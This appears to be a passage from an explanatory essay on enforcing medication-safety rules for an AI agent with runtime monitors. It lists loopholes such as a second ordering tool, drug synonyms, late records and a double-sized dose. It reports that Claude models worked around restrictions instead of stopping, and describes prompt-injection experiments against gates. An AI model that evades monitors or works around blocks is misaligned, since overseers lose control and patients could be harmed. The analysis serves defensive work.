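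What an enforcer can do depends on its control over each event. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, a 2024 study of European data-protection rules, has designers declare for every event whether the enforcer can observe it, cause it or suppress it. For the hospital, the declarations might be:

| Event | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|
| The agent gives a dose | Observe, suppress or cause |
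| A nurse gives a dose | Observe |
| A physician approves a dose | Observe |
| The patient is in severe pain | Observe |
| A minute passes | Observe |

The table shows that the formula for the spacing rule is faulty, because it uses one event, *dose*, for doses from both the agent and nurses. If a nurse gives a second dose too early, the formula becomes false, and the enforcer could not have prevented it. The formula should forbid only the agent from giving a dose too early, but still count doses from both.

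WhyEnf also has a check that would reject the two medication rules before the agent started work. The check allows each event only one role, but the spacing rule needs the agent's dose to be suppressable and the pain rule needs it to be causable. This is a crude way to find conflicts, because the check would also reject the pair if the spacing rule lasted only ten minutes, even though the agent could then always obey both.

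### Ways round the spacing rule

All these results assume that the monitor receives the right events. Palumbo and colleagues state three conditions for their own system's guarantee, and each suggests a kind of loophole. Every action must pass through the monitor, but an agent may find a way around it. The facts supplied to the monitor must be accurate, but a wrong name or a missing record can make a rule fail. The rule itself must not permit the harm, but its author may have left a gap.

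In the table, "visible" means a careful reader could notice the loophole from the rule's text. "Hidden" means the loophole lies in something the text does not show. "Forbidden" means the wording covers the behaviour, although the agent may disobey. Nobody has tested these judgements on readers.

| Loophole | Scenario | Formula | AgentSpec rule | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordering tool | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Forbidden |
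| Another name for the drug | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Forbidden |
| A late record | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| One double-sized dose | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Suppose the agent has a second tool for ordering doses, which sends free-text requests to the pharmacy. AgentSpec's trigger names a single tool, *GiveDose*, so a pharmacist who reads the rule can ask whether there are others. In the scenario and the formula, *dose* might stand for one tool or for ten, and only the code that produces the event shows which. Schneider warns of the same problem with a rule against sending messages, since there may be many ways to send one and the rule's author has to identify them all.

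This loophole matters especially for language-model agents. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most cases where its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Ray's experiments also suggest that blocking changes what an agent does next. Ray planted malicious instructions in what the agent read, then ran 389 tasks with and without a gate. For one of the two gates, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the 22, but a hospital should not assume that an agent will stop once its order is blocked.

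**Another name for the drug.** Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same substance. To cover several drugs, the formula needs a variable d for the drug:

$$G\;\forall d\,\bigl(\textit{dose}(d) \rightarrow \neg O_{[1,359]}\,\textit{dose}(d) \;\lor\; Y(\neg\textit{dose}(d) \;S\; \textit{approval}(d))\bigr)$$

The repeated d shows that the rule compares names, so a pharmacist who knew the notation could ask what happens when one drug has two names. In AgentSpec, the comparison is inside a predicate, where the reader can't see it. The predicate is also a convenient place to fix this, because a programmer can make it look up the active ingredient. A language model that reads the sentence will probably know that both names mean the same drug, so it may do better here than an exact comparison.

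If a nurse gives a dose at 08:00 but doesn't record it until 10:15, the agent finds no dose on record at 10:00 and gives another. None of the four versions prevents this. The formula compares timestamps, which may prompt someone to ask whether they show when the nurse gave the drug or when the nurse recorded it. Someone reading the sentence gets no such prompt, because "within six hours" seems to be about the patient, while the agent can check only the record.

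Hublet and colleagues make accurate timestamps a condition of their guarantee. They also require the interval t between clock ticks to satisfy

$$t > \delta_S + 2\,\delta_{S \leftrightarrow E} + \delta_E$$

Here δ_S is the longest time the system takes to report an event and carry out the enforcer's response, δ_{S↔E} is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and δ_E is the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. If the ward's record-keeping counts as part of the system, a delay of more than two hours requires ticks more than two hours apart, which would make a 30-minute deadline meaningless. Their model also requires that timestamps never decrease, so the enforcer could not put the 08:00 dose in its proper place when the record arrived. If it logged the dose at 10:15 instead, it would count the six hours from the wrong time.

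**One double-sized dose.** The agent can give twice the usual amount at 08:00 and then wait six hours. This breaks no version of the rule, because none of them limits the amount, although a language model might refuse the dose as dangerous. A limit on the total daily amount would cover this case, but only a language that can add can express it. EnfGuard, the same team's newer enforcer, can combine values from many events in this way, and Hublet, Lima and colleagues describe it as faster and more expressive than the tools it succeeds. A pharmacist would still have to supply the limit.
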